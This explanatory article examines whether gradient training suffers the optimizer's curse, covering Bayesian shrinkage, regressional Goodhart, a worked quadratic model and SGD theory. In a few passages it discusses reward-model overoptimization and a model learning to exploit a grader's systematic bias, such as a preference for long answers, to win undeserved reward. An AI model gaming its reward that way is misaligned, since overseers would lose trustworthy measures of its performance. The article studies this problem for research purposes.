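# Does stochastic gradient descent suffer from the optimizer's curse when rewards are noisy?

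## What the optimizer's curse is and what training by gradients changes

The optimizer's curse is a statistical bias in decisions based on noisy estimates. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value and expects to receive that value will on average receive less. This happens even if each estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to belong to an option with a favourable error. James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named the effect in a 2006 paper in *Management Science*. They adopted the idea of "postdecision surprise", the gap between what a decision delivers and what the decision maker expected, from Harrison and March, who wrote about it in 1984.

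Machine learning also optimises noisy scores. Engineers train a model by adjusting its parameters in many small steps to lower a measured loss or raise a measured reward, and wrong labels, small samples and grader mistakes cause errors in the measurement. In 2019, the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether this kind of training brings the same disappointment. The answer is less clear than it looks, because the proof of the curse covers picking from a list, which gradient training does not do.

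### Why the winner disappoints

If each option i has true value μᵢ and an unbiased estimate Xᵢ, then E[Xᵢ] = μᵢ. The largest estimate is always at least as large as any other, so max Xᵢ ≥ Xⱼ for every j. Taking expectations gives E[max Xᵢ] ≥ μⱼ for every j, and therefore E[max Xᵢ] ≥ max μᵢ. The option with the highest estimate is worth at most max μᵢ, so on average its estimate is at least as high as its true value. A similar proof in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on model selection, shows that the average gap is strictly positive whenever the estimates leave some chance of a wrong choice.

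*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. This average is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten, so it keeps growing but more slowly as options are added.

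The size of the curse depends on whether the estimates' errors are independent. Smith and Winkler also consider two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the winner's estimate is too high on average by half the fixed amount. If the two errors always agree, the average overestimate is zero. An error that shifts every estimate equally cannot favour one option, so only differences between the errors cause the curse.

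### A wrong estimate and a wrong choice

In the three-option example, the estimate is wrong but the choice does no harm, because every option is worth the same. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of value, not a bad decision. That definition is right, but noise can also make the decision worse, so it helps to distinguish two quantities. *Inflation* is the reported score of the optimiser's final result minus its true score. *Lost performance* is how much lower that true score is than it would have been if the optimiser had run without noise.

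Inflation and lost performance need not move together. Smith and Winkler set the three true values to −Δ, 0 and +Δ and kept the errors as before. Their original figures for this case were too low because of a faulty simulation, and *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the right ones. At Δ = 0, inflation is 0.85 and lost performance is zero. At Δ = 1, inflation falls to 0.54, but the decision maker picks a wrong option 27% of the time. Each wrong pick lowers the true value obtained by at least 1, so lost performance is at least 0.27. At Δ = 3, the decision maker picks the best option 98% of the time and both quantities are below 0.1. Noise harms the choice most when the differences between options are large enough to affect performance but still small enough for errors to hide the best option.

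Unequal error sizes make the optimizer's curse worse, because options with larger errors are more likely to get extreme scores. A reader's comment under Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) illustrates this with ten boxes of coins. One box is labeled 50, with almost no error. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die and range from 36 to 60. Someone who picks the box labeled 60 overestimates it by 15 coins and gets about 5 fewer than they would have from the box labeled 50.

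### The Bayesian remedy

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and to combine it with what one knew beforehand. Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance V, and that errors are normal with mean zero and variance s². Given an estimate x, the expected true value is

m + (x − m) · V/(V + s²).

The fraction V/(V + s²) is the share of the variance between estimates that comes from real differences between options. It is close to 1 when the errors are small relative to those differences, so the correction barely changes the estimate, and close to 0 when the errors are relatively large, so the correction moves the estimate most of the way to the prior mean m.

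Suppose the true values of the three options now vary around zero with variance 1, and the errors also have variance 1. The estimates then have variance 2, and the highest of them averages 0.85 × √2, or about 1.20. The shrinkage factor is one half, so the winner's true value averages 0.60, and inflation is 0.60. Without noise, the decision maker would have picked the best of the three true values, which averages 0.85, so lost performance is about 0.25. Halving every estimate lowers the winner's average estimate from 1.20 to 0.60, which removes the inflation. It recovers none of the lost performance, because it doesn't change the order of the estimates and the information needed for a better choice is missing.

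When error variances are unequal, shrinkage can change which option is chosen. With V = 1 and m = 0 as before, an estimate of 3 with error variance 4 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 1.5 with error variance 0.25 shrinks to 1.2, so the second option becomes the better choice. The shape of the error distribution can also change the choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example in which true values have variance 1 and the error is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. An estimate of 9.5 then almost certainly belongs to an option worth −0.5, and an estimate of −8.5 to one worth 1.5, so a Bayesian would prefer the second despite its much lower estimate.

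Choosing by the corrected values removes inflation on average and never gives a lower expected true value than choosing by the raw ones. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves both results, which hold only if the prior matches how true values vary. A decision maker who assumes that true values vary more than they do will shrink the estimates too little, and some inflation will remain. Demski and Garrabrant add that the Bayesian calculation is often intractable in the cases people care about, including learning theory.

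### Regressional Goodhart

In AI safety, the same tendency is called regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) divides the law into four mechanisms, and this one is named after regression to the mean. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models the measure as the goal plus normally distributed noise. A very high measurement then probably reflects both a high goal value and high noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. Garrabrant's example is height as a proxy for basketball ability. The two are correlated, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who is 6′3″.

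Demski and Garrabrant treat regressional Goodhart and the optimizer's curse as the same thing, while Garrabrant's earlier post lists the curse as one example among several, next to the winner's curse in auctions. The shrinkage calculation is the same in either case. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) apply the formula above to a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, assuming that its score equals the true reward plus independent noise. They conclude that if this simple kind of regressional Goodhart were the only problem with the score, true reward would still rise whenever measured reward rose, but by less. Garrabrant accordingly calls regressional Goodhart the most benign of the four mechanisms and advises choosing the option with the highest proxy value anyway. The coin boxes show that this advice is unsafe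 when some options have much larger errors than others.

### How gradient training works

In supervised training, a model learns from examples with known answers. A loss f(w; ξ) measures how badly a model with parameters w does on an example ξ. The goal is a low average loss over everything the model might meet. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, calls this average the expected risk, F(w) = E[f(w; ξ)]. Computing it requires knowing the full distribution of examples, so in practice people use the empirical risk, the average loss over the n examples they have collected.

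Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss by repeated small steps. At step k the algorithm takes a few examples, the *minibatch*, and computes the gradient gₖ of their average loss, which is the direction in parameter space along which that loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a little the other way:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − γₖgₖ.

The factor γₖ is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the step. Each step takes little computation because the minibatch may hold a single example out of millions, but the resulting gradient is only a rough estimate of the gradient for the whole distribution.

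In reinforcement learning, the model is not given a correct answer to imitate, only a reward r for the output it produced. A *policy gradient* method samples an output y from the model and moves the parameters in the direction (r − b)∇log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model assigned to y and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. This update makes y more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below.

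### Why the curse may not carry over

The proof of the optimizer's curse relies on an argmax, a rule that picks the highest-scoring option from a set. SGD never compares two versions of the model to keep the one that scores higher. It computes a gradient at the current parameters, takes a step and discards the minibatch.

There is also reason to think that the errors cancel, because the estimated gradient is unbiased if the examples in a minibatch are independent of the current parameters: E[gₖ | wₖ] = ∇F(wₖ). The errors still move the parameters, but they favour no direction on average. Random errors in a reward behave the same way. An error e in the reward for output y adds e∇log p(y) to the policy gradient, and this term averages zero if e averages zero for every output. Independence holds during a first pass through a dataset, when the current parameters depend only on examples already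 used. *Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) states that, in general, one pass in an order chosen without regard to the data has the same distribution as fresh sampling from the unknown source.

Gradient noise can lower a model's true performance even when the gradient is unbiased. If the learning rate stays above zero, the noise keeps the parameters scattered around the optimum. This does not inflate the model's measured performance, though, because a new batch of examples would give an unbiased estimate of performance wherever the parameters ended up.

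One reason to expect the curse is that inflation grows with the number of options, and a neural network has a practically unlimited number of parameter settings. If training amounted to picking the best-scoring setting on a fixed dataset, the curse would apply in full. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, show that a decision that minimises average cost over a fixed sample looks better on that sample than it really is, and they identify this with both the optimizer's curse and overfitting. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, describe the same problem in learning theory. A standard bound limits the gap between measured and true error for a predictor fixed in advance, but not for one chosen by looking at the measured error.

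SGD can acquire the same bias without explicitly comparing candidates. On a second pass, the parameters already depend on the examples, including their errors, so the gradient is no longer an unbiased estimate of the expected risk's gradient. The steps now lead towards the minimum of the empirical risk, and a run that reaches it has whatever bias that minimum has. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) proves that in some problems one additional pass can cause severe overfitting. Some other training methods do take an explicit maximum, such as Q-learning, which uses the highest of several estimated action values.

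### Fresh noise and persistent error

The two cases differ in whether the error repeats. *Fresh noise* is error that takes an independent value each time something is scored, such as a tired grader's slips. *Persistent error* is the same every time the same output or parameter setting is scored. For example, a grader using a wrong answer key will mark the same correct answer wrong every time.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models panels of judges with a similar division of the error, and his formula for averages shows why the division matters. If k scores of one item each have error variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]. Averaging a hundred scores therefore reduces the variance a hundredfold if the noise is fresh (ρ = 0), but not at all if the error is fully persistent (ρ = 1). A long training run scores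 similar outputs many times, so its many small steps do some of this averaging, but this reduces only the part of the error that changes between scores.

Whether the noise is fresh or persistent also determines how easy inflation is to detect. With fresh noise, scoring the finished model again gives an unbiased figure, because the new errors did not influence its training. With persistent error, rescoring repeats the original error, and only a measurement with independent errors, such as a score on examples held back from training or from a different grader, will reveal the inflation. Persistent errors that depend on a recognisable feature of the output, such as a grader's bias toward long answers, are *systematic*. A model can learn to produce that feature, and will then receive undeserved reward on new questions as well as old ones.

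## A one-parameter problem solved exactly

In 2019, Garrabrant asked how gradient descent interacts with Goodhart's law. Garrabrant doubted that local search, which improves a single option through a series of small changes, fits the common picture of optimisation as sampling many options and keeping one with a high score. The concern came from AI safety. Suppose an AI system proposes rocket designs and a person approves or rejects them. Garrabrant's intuition was that approval is a good sign that a rocket works if the system ignored approval while producing the designs, but a bad sign if it used local search to raise a predicted approval score.

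The experiment proposed with the question uses a true function and a proxy for it, such as the true function plus random error. One group consists of points drawn at random. In the second group, each point is improved by a few gradient steps on the proxy. The experiment keeps only the points whose proxy scores fall in the same narrow, high band, then compares the true values of the two groups. Because their proxy scores are nearly equal, the group with the lower true values has the larger inflation.

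In a reply, Evan Hubinger described a version of this that he and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen ran with small neural networks. The true function was a network with ten inputs and three hidden layers of ten neurons. They first trained it on 1,023 random points, because untrained networks were so smooth that a proxy could fit them easily. The proxy was a second network of the same shape, trained on the true function's values at only 50 points. They then drew a million random points, made a copy of each, and moved the copies 50 gradient steps up the proxy. They sorted all the points into narrow bins by proxy score and compared the average true values of the original and moved points within each bin. They averaged the results over ten repetitions.

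At the same proxy score, points improved by gradient steps were fairly consistently worse than random ones. The result reversed when Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen trained the proxy to match the true function's gradients at the sampled points instead of its values. A likely reason is that gradient steps follow slopes, and 50 values in ten dimensions give little information about slopes. As a check, they took the best of 100 random points by proxy score. At equal scores, these were no worse than single random points, as expected, because they were selected only by that score.

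*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) is a later paper on a related question. It treats accuracy on the training examples as the reported score and accuracy on new examples as the true one. It estimates how well a typical randomly chosen network does on new examples if it classifies every training example correctly, and compares this with networks trained by gradient descent. The trained networks were more accurate on new examples. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, one architecture reached 28.5% accuracy on new images by random choice and 55.9% by SGD. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0% and 81.7%. SGD's advantage was smaller at 600 examples than at 30 for all three architectures on both datasets. The networks' weights were restricted to two values, which made the estimate feasible but is not true of ordinary networks.

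In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a simplified kind of network, drawing random weights until some fit the training data works worse as the network gets wider, eventually doing no better than ignoring the data. They also proved that it works better as the network gets deeper. So whether gradient steps or random sampling exploits errors more depends on the functions involved.

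These comparisons also don't show how large the inflation is or how it depends on whether errors repeat. A problem with one parameter is simple enough to solve by algebra, which answers both questions.

### The same error at every step

Let the true objective be −½hθ², a hill with its peak at θ = 0. The curvature h is positive and sets how sharply the hill falls away. The optimiser sees the noisy objective

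−½hθ² + εθ,

where ε is a random number with mean zero and variance s². The error εθ tilts the hill to one side. For any θ fixed in advance the error averages zero, so the noisy objective is unbiased, as in the standard setting of the optimizer's curse. Its gradient is −hθ + ε, and each training step adds η times this gradient to θ, where η is the learning rate. Training starts at θ = 0, the true peak, so noise causes all of the movement.

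With h = 1, this is estimating a mean by squared error. If the true mean is zero, an observation x gives the score −½(x − θ)², whose gradient is x − θ, so ε is the observation. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) uses the same example, in which the best fit to several observations is their average.

Suppose first that the error is persistent, so that ε keeps one value throughout training. Each step covers a fraction ηh of the remaining distance to the noisy peak at ε/h, which gives

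θₜ = (ε/h)(1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ)

after t steps. The parameter converges to ε/h if ηh is below 2. There the noisy score is ε²/(2h) and the true score is −ε²/(2h). Averaged over ε, inflation is therefore s²/h and lost performance is s²/(2h). An argmax over every possible θ would pick the same point and have exactly the same bias. SGD compares no candidates here, but it suffers the full optimizer's curse.

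Before convergence, inflation is (s²/h)(1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ), and lost performance is s²/(2h) times the square of the same bracket. With h = 1, s = 1 and η = 0.1, the values are:

| Steps | Inflation | Lost performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Inflation initially grows faster than lost performance. After one step, inflation has reached a tenth of its final value, while lost performance has reached only a hundredth. The true score is nearly flat around its peak, so a small move barely lowers it, but the tilt already raises the reported score.

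Stopping early limits both quantities, but a run that starts at the true peak makes this look too easy, since the best policy would be not to train at all. Suppose instead that training starts at a distance of 1 from the peak, where the true score is −0.5. Training to convergence gives an average true score of −0.5 again, so on average it achieves nothing. Stopping after seven steps gives −0.25. In general, if the starting distance is D, the best stopping point lies a fraction

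D²/(D² + s²/h²)

of the way to the noisy peak. This is the Bayesian shrinkage factor V/(V + s²) from the previous section, with D² as the variance of true values and s²/h² as the variance of the error in the peak's position. Unlike shrinking the estimates in a list, stopping early changes which θ the optimiser ends with, so it can recover some lost performance. To find the best moment, though, one needs to know roughly how far away the peak is and how large the error is.

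Inflation is finite in this example, even though θ can take infinitely many values. Inflation grows as options with independent errors are added to a list, but here a single random number ε determines the error at every θ. Searching more finely therefore gives the optimiser no additional independent errors to exploit.

### A new error at every step

Now suppose the noise is fresh, so each step draws its own ε. In the example of the mean, every step uses a new observation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) studied this case with many parameters in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* and called it the "noisy quadratic model". They chose fresh draws because they did not want to model overfitting. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) builds on the model to predict the losses of large models. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026)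 uses it to compare training methods and calls it "deliberately minimal".

Each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηh and adds η times the new error. The variance v of θ therefore settles where

v = (1 − ηh)²v + η²s²,

which gives v = ηs²/(h(2 − ηh)). The parameter never converges. It jitters around the true peak with an average of zero, and the lost performance is ½hv, or ηs²/(2(2 − ηh)). With h = 1, s = 1 and η = 0.1, the variance is 0.053 and the lost performance is 0.026, about a nineteenth of the 0.5 under persistent error.

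The jitter depends on the learning rate. In the lecture slides *Stochasticity and Parellelism*, Grosse (2021) points out that a higher rate brings the parameters to their final level of performance faster, but that level is worse. Under persistent error, the learning rate affects only the speed, because the final point ε/h does not depend on η.

Whether the reported score is too high depends on which draw is used to compute it. A new draw ε′ gives the score −½hθ² + ε′θ. The new error is independent of θ, so ε′θ averages zero and the score is not inflated. If the score instead uses the draw ε from the optimiser's last step, it is too high because that step moved θ by η times an expression containing ε. The average of εθ after the step is ηs², or 0.1 in the example, so the score is inflated by this amount on average even though the optimiser saw the draw only once.

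*SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error* (Roberts, 2021) derives the same effect for any smooth model, to first order in the learning rate η. One step on a batch of N examples improves the loss on that batch by η·tr(Σ)/N more than it improves the loss on new examples. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples, and tr(Σ) is the sum of their variances over all parameters. In the one-parameter problem, tr(Σ)/N is s². The formula also covers a batch that shares some examples with the training batch. If the two batches are the same size and share half their examples, the bias is half as large.

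### Scoring a batch before training on it

If θ is scored on the next draw before the training step, the score is unbiased, because θ depends only on earlier draws. If it is scored after the step, the score is too high by ηs². Standard training code computes the loss on a batch to get the gradient and only then updates the parameters. On a first pass through the data, the usual training curve, which plots these losses, therefore measures performance on examples the model has not yet learned from. On a second pass, scoring before the update no longer prevents the bias, because the model has already learned from the same examples.

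The inflation on a used draw fades as training continues, because every later step multiplies the draw's contribution to θ by 1 − ηh. After j more steps, the inflation is ηs²(1 − ηh)ʲ. In the example, it falls from 0.1 to 0.035 after ten more steps and to 0.0005 after fifty. For a given number of steps since the optimiser used the draw, the inflation is the same early and late in training.

Language models show much the same pattern. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 100 million parameters on 500 billion tokens (word fragments), without repeating data and with a constant learning rate. They saved copies of the model during training and compared each copy's loss on past data with its loss on unseen data. The advantage was largest on data seen about 0.15 billion tokens earlier, and had mostly disappeared by some point between 1 and 5 billion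 tokens back. The curves for copies saved at 20 billion and 500 billion tokens overlapped fully, as the formula predicts. But the formula predicts the largest advantage on the last batch, not after a short delay.

In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) re-scored training batches with the finished model's weights, in 600 runs with models of up to 3.9 billion parameters. Early batches scored about the same as unseen data. In runs where the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the steps, the batches that scored best came from before the drop, and the last batches scored worse.

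The one-parameter problem gives the same result. If the learning rate is 0.1 for 70 steps and then 0.001 for 30, the inflation at the end is 0.097 on the seventieth draw and 0.001 on the last. Bergsma and colleagues also derive these weights from a quadratic model, but find that the weights alone do not predict the real curves. Early batches lose their influence faster than the weights predict. They suggest this happens because the best parameters for a given batch shift as the rest of the model changes, which cannot happen on a fixed hill.

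### Many draws, each used once

Fresh noise still affects the final θ when the learning rate shrinks. Suppose the optimiser has n draws, uses each once, and sets the learning rate at step t to 1/(ht). Each step then updates a running average, and θ ends at the mean of the n draws divided by h. This value maximises the average of the n noisy objectives, so a single pass finds the argmax on its sample.

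The mean of n independent errors has variance s²/n. Replacing s² with s²/n in the results for persistent error gives an average inflation of s²/(nh) on the used draws and a lost performance of s²/(2nh). Training absorbs fresh noise as it does persistent error, but the amount is inversely proportional to the number of draws. With one draw, the two cases are identical. With a hundred draws and h = s = 1, inflation is 0.01 and lost performance is 0.005. No method could do much better because, as Grosse notes, the expected loss above the minimum in the noisy quadratic model cannot fall faster than in proportion to 1/n.

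We can score this run in four ways. The true score of the final θ averages −0.005. Scoring it again on the hundred draws used in training gives +0.005, above the best achievable true score of zero. Scoring it on new draws gives −0.005, which matches the true score. Averaging the scores that the optimiser recorded before each step gives −0.026. Each recorded score was unbiased for the value of θ at that step, but most of those values were worse than the final one, so the average understates the final model's score.

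If new draws are hard to obtain, one can hold back some of the existing hundred for testing. Training on 80 and testing on the other 20 gives an unbiased score but raises lost performance from 0.005 to 0.00625.

A constant learning rate of 0.1 on the same hundred draws gives almost the same average inflation on the used draws, 0.01, but the lost performance is 0.026, about five times the earlier loss. The inflation barely changes because the contributions of all the draws to θ add up to nearly the same total. But the constant rate concentrates those contributions on the most recent draws, so it averages out less of the noise. A small gap between the scores on old and new data therefore doesn't prove that noise has done little harm.

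Most real errors are partly fresh and partly persistent. By Arbuzov's formula for the variance of an average, scoring on the same hundred draws used for optimization gives an inflation of 0.01 if the draws are uncorrelated and 0.109 if their correlation is 0.1. In the correlated case, scoring on new draws from the same source lowers the inflation only to 0.1.

### More than one parameter

If each parameter has its own hill and independent error, the results add up across parameters. With d parameters of equal curvature and noise, persistent error causes inflation of ds²/h and lost performance of ds²/(2h). For a thousand parameters with h = s = 1, the inflation is 1,000 and the lost performance is 500. With a hundred draws, each used once, and a shrinking learning rate, these fall to 10 and 5. With fresh draws at a constant learning rate of 0.1, lost performance is 26, and the score on the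 draw just used is too high by 100.

This growth is much faster than in a list of options, where going from two options to ten raised inflation only from 0.56 to 1.54. Each extra parameter adds a separate choice with its own error to fit, whereas an extra option only adds a candidate to a single choice. To keep inflation constant, the number of draws has to grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

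The final inflation s²/h is largest in flat directions, where h is small and the gradient of the true objective only weakly counteracts the error. Training is also slowest in these directions. With h = 0.01, s = 1 and η = 0.1, inflation from persistent error would eventually reach 100, but after a hundred steps it is only 9.5. A short training run therefore avoids most of the inflation that flat directions could cause.

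Iyengar and colleagues prove a general version of s²/(nh) for smooth problems without constraints. The average score on the sample is too good by Tr(H⁻¹C)/n, plus terms that vanish faster than 1/n. Here H is the matrix of curvatures of the true objective, C is the covariance of the gradients from single examples at the optimum, and the trace Tr sums the diagonal. With one parameter, Tr(H⁻¹C) reduces to s²/h. Constraints on the solution lower the bias. Statisticians have long known the expression Tr(H⁻¹C)/n as the Takeuchi information criterion. In the simplest regression problems, where the model has the right form, the expression reduces to d/n, the number of parameters divided by the number of examples.

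Neural networks follow the formula only under some conditions. Thomas and colleagues note that in most cases the parameter count alone predicts the gap between training and test loss poorly. In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures on four datasets and estimated the full expression for each. The estimates correlated well with the gap in networks close to the "neural tangent kernel" regime, where networks are so wide that their parameters barely move during training and the loss is roughly quadratic. Outside this regime the correlation disappeared. The linear growth with d is thus a result about quadratic problems, and multiplying s²/(nh) by a large network's parameter count would not predict that network's inflation.

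### What the quadratic leaves out

The hill has one peak, and a small error moves that peak a small distance. With two peaks of nearly equal height, a tiny persistent error can make an argmax switch from one to the other. Gradient steps usually climb the peak nearest the starting point, even if the other is higher. The result then depends on the start as well as on the noise. Running several starts and keeping the best result adds an explicit maximum.

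The error also has an unusually simple shape, a constant tilt. Suppose h = 1 and the error is instead a fine ripple, 0.01·sin(1000θ). It never changes the score by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 10, steeper than the true hill anywhere within a distance of 10 from the peak. Starting at θ = 9, gradient ascent with very small steps would stop at a nearby ripple with a true score of about −40. The reported score would be within 0.01 of the true score, but the true score would be about 40 below its maximum. An argmax would end with a true score no lower than −0.02. A single tall, narrow spike of error would instead mislead an argmax, which finds the spike wherever it is, while gradient steps that start elsewhere will probably miss it. The proxy's slopes also mattered separately from its values in Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's experiment.

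The averages depend on the error's distribution only through its variance. The distribution's shape matters more in other models of optimisation. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers selection for a high sum of true value and independent error. It concludes that strong optimisation is safe if the error is light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are very rare, and unwise if it is heavy-tailed. Heavy tails can matter in the quadratic problem too, because average inflation is infinite if the error's variance is infinite.

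Finally, the draws come from the same distribution whatever θ is. This is true of a fixed set of labelled examples, but not of reinforcement learning, where the model produces the outputs that the grader scores. Changing θ then changes which errors occur, and if some of them are systematic, the average error can rise during training.

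## One pass or several passes over the same data

In the one-parameter problem, a single pass with a shrinking learning rate ended at the argmax on its sample, so further passes could not have improved the fit. With many parameters, a second pass can change the result a great deal. Theorists usually study this in stochastic convex optimisation, where they can prove how well SGD does after one pass and after several.

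### The guarantee for one pass

The learner receives n independent examples and looks for parameters w with a low true loss F(w), which is the expected risk from the first section. F is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points and never falls below any of its tangents. Convexity helps because local slopes then provide information about the whole function, and every local minimum is a global one (Chewi, 2026, *Lectures on Optimization*). The setup here also assumes that no gradient is longer than G and that training starts within a distance D of the best parameters w*. The *excess true loss* of a result w is F(w) − F(w*).

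A classical theorem by Nemirovski and Yudin, which Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021), in *SGD*, restate, guarantees that one pass with a learning rate of order 1/√n reaches an excess true loss of order 1/√n. The number of parameters does not enter the guarantee. The proof is an *online-to-batch conversion*, which turns a fact about a sequence of steps into a fact about performance on new data:

1. Track the squared distance to w*. One step with gradient gₜ changes it from ‖wₜ − w*‖² to ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2η gₜ·(wₜ − w*) + η²‖gₜ‖². Adding up the n steps shows that gₜ·(wₜ − w*) averages at most D²/(2ηn) + ηG²/2. This is pure algebra and holds for any examples in any order.
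2. Example t played no part in producing wₜ, so the expected value of gₜ given wₜ is the true gradient ∇F(wₜ). The limit from step 1 therefore also holds, in expectation, for ∇F(wₜ)·(wₜ − w*).
3. F lies above its tangent at wₜ, so F(wₜ) − F(w*) is at most ∇F(wₜ)·(wₜ − w*). The limit now applies to the average excess true loss over the run.
4. By convexity, the average of all the wₜ has a true loss no higher than the average of their true losses. Setting η = D/(G√n) gives this averaged model an expected excess true loss of at most DG/√n.

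With D = G = 1 and 10,000 examples, the limit is 0.01. Step 4 also implies that the average of the losses recorded just before each update is, in expectation, at least the averaged model's true loss, so the training curve from a single pass does not systematically understate that model's loss.

Choosing the parameters with the lowest training loss can fail where one pass of SGD over the same examples succeeds. Kale and colleagues give each example a sign, +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and a random string of bits, one for each parameter. The loss is the sign times the distance from w to w*, counting only the parameters whose bit is 1. Positive signs are more common, so the true loss is lowest at w*, where it is zero. But if there are more than 2ⁿ parameters for n examples, there is a good chance that one of them has bit 0 in every positive example and bit 1 in every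 negative one. Moving one unit away from w* along that parameter gives a training loss of about −0.4 and a true loss of 0.1, so minimising the training loss leads in that direction. Kale and colleagues prove that for any penalty on the parameters fixed in advance, there is a problem of this type where minimising the training loss plus the penalty leaves an excess true loss that does not shrink as n grows. One pass of SGD still achieves an excess of order 1/√n, because the argument above needs only the true loss F to be convex, not the loss on each example.

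### Good results from bad gradients

Each gradient in that argument may be far from the true one. In *Making Progress Based on False Discoveries*, Livni (2022) asks whether estimating the gradients accurately would require more data than finding the optimum. The question comes from adaptive data analysis, the study of how many questions one can answer accurately from a fixed dataset when each question depends on earlier answers. Gradient descent fits this description because each step uses the data to estimate the gradient at a point that depends on earlier estimates.

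To get within ε of the lowest true loss, SGD needs on the order of 1/ε² examples. Livni considers a method that takes 1/ε² steps and needs every gradient to be accurate to within ε, which would take about 1/ε⁴ examples if each step used a new batch. Livni proves that an analyst free to ask for gradients at any point needs at least 1/ε³ examples, and that gradient descent needs at least about 1/ε^2.5 under two restrictive assumptions about how the gradient estimates are produced. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, SGD needs 10,000 examples, while gradient descent with accurate gradients needs at least 100,000 under those assumptions.

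Reusing the data can make the gradients biased as well as noisy. When gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step, the gradient can be wrong at the second step by an amount that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. With n examples, gradient descent can still reach an excess true loss of order 1/√n by taking n² steps with a learning rate of n^(−3/2). The smaller steps help by making the result less sensitive to any single example, not by making the gradients more accurate.

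One-pass SGD can also produce the reverse of the optimizer's curse, where a model looks worse on its training data than it is. In *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) construct convex problems in which the true loss comes within order 1/√n of the optimum, where n is the number of training examples, but the training loss is too high by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. This happens because SGD moves in directions that raise the loss on earlier examples but not on later ones, and on very few new ones.

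Inflation of that size cannot occur after one pass if the loss on every example is convex, because the lowest training loss is then on average not far below the lowest true loss. But if only the true loss F is convex, Koren and colleagues show that the training loss can be too low by an amount of order η²n, which is a constant at the usual learning rate of η = 1/√n. The finished model is close to optimal, but rescoring it on its training examples would greatly overstate how good it is.

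### What a second pass can do

Only step 2 of the online-to-batch argument fails on a second pass, because wₜ then depends on example t. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* shows how much can go wrong. From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess true loss is of order

1/(ηT) + η√T,

up to a constant ceiling, where T is the total number of steps. The first term is the cost of not having moved far enough, and the second is the cost of overfitting. With the learning rate that is best for one pass, η = 1/√n, the second term reaches the ceiling after two passes.

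For 10,000 examples, again ignoring constants, one pass at a learning rate of 0.01 gives an excess of 0.01. A second pass at the same rate can raise the excess to the ceiling. Even at 0.0006, the rate that minimises the formula for two passes, the excess is 0.17. Reducing it to about 0.02 takes 10,000 passes at a rate of one millionth, which matches the n² tiny steps that Livni describes for full gradient descent.

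The proof builds a problem in which SGD finds a direction that looks harmless only by chance and moves along it. Each example contains a random half of a set of directions, and its loss rises if the parameters move far enough along any of them. There are more than 2ⁿ directions, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being missing from all n training examples, so there is a good chance that at least one is missing from all of them. Moving far enough along that direction raises the loss on half of all new examples but not on the training set.

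During the first pass, the parameters barely move, but their tiny changes encode which examples have been processed. By the end of the pass, they encode the whole training set. The loss has kinks, where several slopes are valid gradients, so the gradient can depend on this encoded information. In the second pass, the gradients move the parameters step by step along the direction missing from the training examples. This cannot happen earlier because the parameters cannot depend on which directions the remaining examples will contain.

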